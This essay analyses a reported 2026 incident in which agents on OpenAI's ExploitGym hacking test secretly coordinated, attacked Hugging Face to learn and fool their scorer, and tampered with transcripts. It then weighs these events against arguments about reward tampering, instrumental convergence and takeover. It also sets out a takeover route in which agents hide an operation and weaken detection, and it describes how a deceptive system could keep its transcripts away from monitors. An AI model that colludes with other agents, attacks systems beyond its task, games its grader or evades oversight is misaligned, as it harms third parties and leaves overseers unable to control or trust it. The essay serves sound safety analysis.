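OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on ExploitGym, a test in which they try to break into sample programs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had set up a way to exchange messages. These agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

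The test mistakenly included impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the work, but they expected the automated scorer to check their method. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

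In 2011, Ring and Orseau described a hypothetical agent that faked its own rewards. The agents that tampered with their scorer are the closest example anyone has seen outside a laboratory exercise, though their task was impossible, so they gave up nothing by tampering. Turner had doubted that trained networks would aim at reward at all. That doubt looks weaker for these agents, because their written reasoning was largely about the scorer, although a passing score in a test isn't quite the same as the reward used to train them.

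The attack is also a fair example of instrumental convergence. Nobody gave the agents the goal of entering another company's systems, but they did it because it seemed useful for something else. This supports only the modest version of the claim, not the strong one that Thorstad thinks nobody has established.

Much of the argument since then has been about motive. Cotra, one of the investigators, found the agents' aims alarming. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A commenter on her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, suggesting that the system might have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that talking to others or influencing the evaluator had become useful for that.

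The commenter's reading explains most of what happened. The agents were trying to get a passing score, so they targeted the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account under the same title, adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The agents tampered with about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, but the tampering they found consisted of small, obvious trials aimed at the scorer.

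Cotra reports that agents were often willing to help the group when this did nothing for their own tasks, and that some ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. The agents may have been imitating people, since the models had learned from human writing. Their messages can sound very human. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the others, and Cotra noticed them pressing each other to make sacrifices much as people would. The founders of Mechanize had argued the year before that AIs would have recognisably human drives, and the messages fit that theory better than one in which AIs' drives are wholly alien. But people also organise conspiracies, so human-like drives would give the company under attack little reassurance.

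The evidence on Cegłowski's claim about complex motivations is mixed. The agents kept to their assignment instead of writing poems or arguing on the internet, and they pursued a narrow goal by very elaborate means, which Gray had said was possible. But a passage quoted in the comments on the report's LessWrong copy describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Gray had answered the lazy roommate argument by saying that companies would have little reason to build an idle machine. This fits OpenAI's description of its own model, which was behind most of the activity, as "highly persistent".

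The evidence supports only limited conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read transcripts too long for people, though they said these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. Another commenter on the LessWrong copy wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that American air crash investigators have. The agents were also an unusual sample, since OpenAI had asked them to hack, given some of them impossible tasks, and used a model built not to give up. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that somebody still has to establish what motives lay behind such incidents and how training produced them.

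### A program on a server

If Cegłowski was right that an AI on a server would be "lacking agency in the world", a program without a body should be able to do very little without first persuading someone to help.

The agents worked through software, without persuading anyone, and the attack lasted days. This is strong evidence against the claim as he put it. His own joke about an insecure webcam showed why he was wrong, since a program on a server can reach that webcam too. Companies have since deliberately given agents a great deal of agency. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checked their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000, though some were presumably false alarms.

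His broader point about dependence has held up better. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and most of their activity died down when their runs ended. They never controlled a power supply or a factory. People still control the hardware and can shut it off, so a commenter on Cotra's post could reasonably ask why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connection.

Cegłowski thought that intelligence belongs to groups more than to individual minds. The incident supports him, though he might not have welcomed the example, because the agents together reached results that none could have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failure for the rest. Gray replied to the Gilligan's Island argument that software can pool its abilities much faster than people can. On this evidence he was right, since more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message.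 But the incident is little evidence of how they would do at something slower than computing, such as building a power station.

### Decisive power and patience

Nobody has tested whether an AI could gain decisive power over humanity, and nobody could safely run the full experiment. Cotra's "more than 50%" is an intuitive estimate of progress toward something that has never happened. In an expanded version of her post, she described one way it could happen. AI agents would set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, bring newer models into it, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would hand more and more of its work to AI, and governments would come to depend on the same models. The agents could then seize power by force.

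That is a conjunctive argument, with the same strengths and weaknesses as Carlsmith's. The July incident raises the probability of the early steps, since agents organised in secret and tried to alter records. It has much less bearing on the later steps, which require a company and a government to keep trusting their systems for a long time. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises mostly doubted the later steps, and nothing that happened at Hugging Face shows they were wrong.

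The other gap is patient deception. The July agents behaved badly while they were weak and left tens of thousands of messages behind, whereas in Bostrom's treacherous turn a weak machine behaves well until it is strong. Cotra herself writes that the agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky or play the long game". They are evidence against the idea that every AI with unwelcome aims will hide them until it can win. This helps the people in charge, who can detect the unwelcome aims of such systems early.

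Monitoring provides little evidence about a system that could wait before acting on hidden aims. Anthropic's second layer of monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at around 50 of the most serious. A system practicing long-term deception would try to keep its transcripts out of both groups. Researchers can make evasion harder, for instance by suppressing a model's recognition of tests, but they have no confirmed case of such deception to calibrate their methods on.

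At the end of August 2026, Cotra expected that by about the end of February 2027 the best agents would be capable of the first step of her route, setting up a hidden operation. She will have been right if companies discover one, but critics who want to count the lack of a discovery against her will need some evidence that companies could have found an operation if it was there.
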